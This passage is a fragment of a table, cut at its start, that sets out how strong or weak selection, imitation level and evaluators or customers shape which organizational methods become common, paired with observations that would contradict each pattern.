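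| Strong | Low | Evaluators | Organizations that fail inspections close, but newcomers fail about as often as before | Newcomers' first scores keep rising although their founders don't know the test |
| Weak | High | Customers | The methods that owners copied most remain common, including inefficient ones | Closures and slow growth soon remove an inefficient method |
| Weak | High | Evaluators | Early approved designs remain common, along with their harmless quirks and undetected faults | Designs with better scores soon replace them through closures and copying |
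| Weak | Low | Customers | Methods vary widely and mostly reflect their designers' choices | One profitable method takes over although nobody copies or redesigns anything |
| Weak | Low | Evaluators | Conduct varies widely, and test results have little effect on which methods become common | Differences in closure or growth soon make high-scoring methods dominant |
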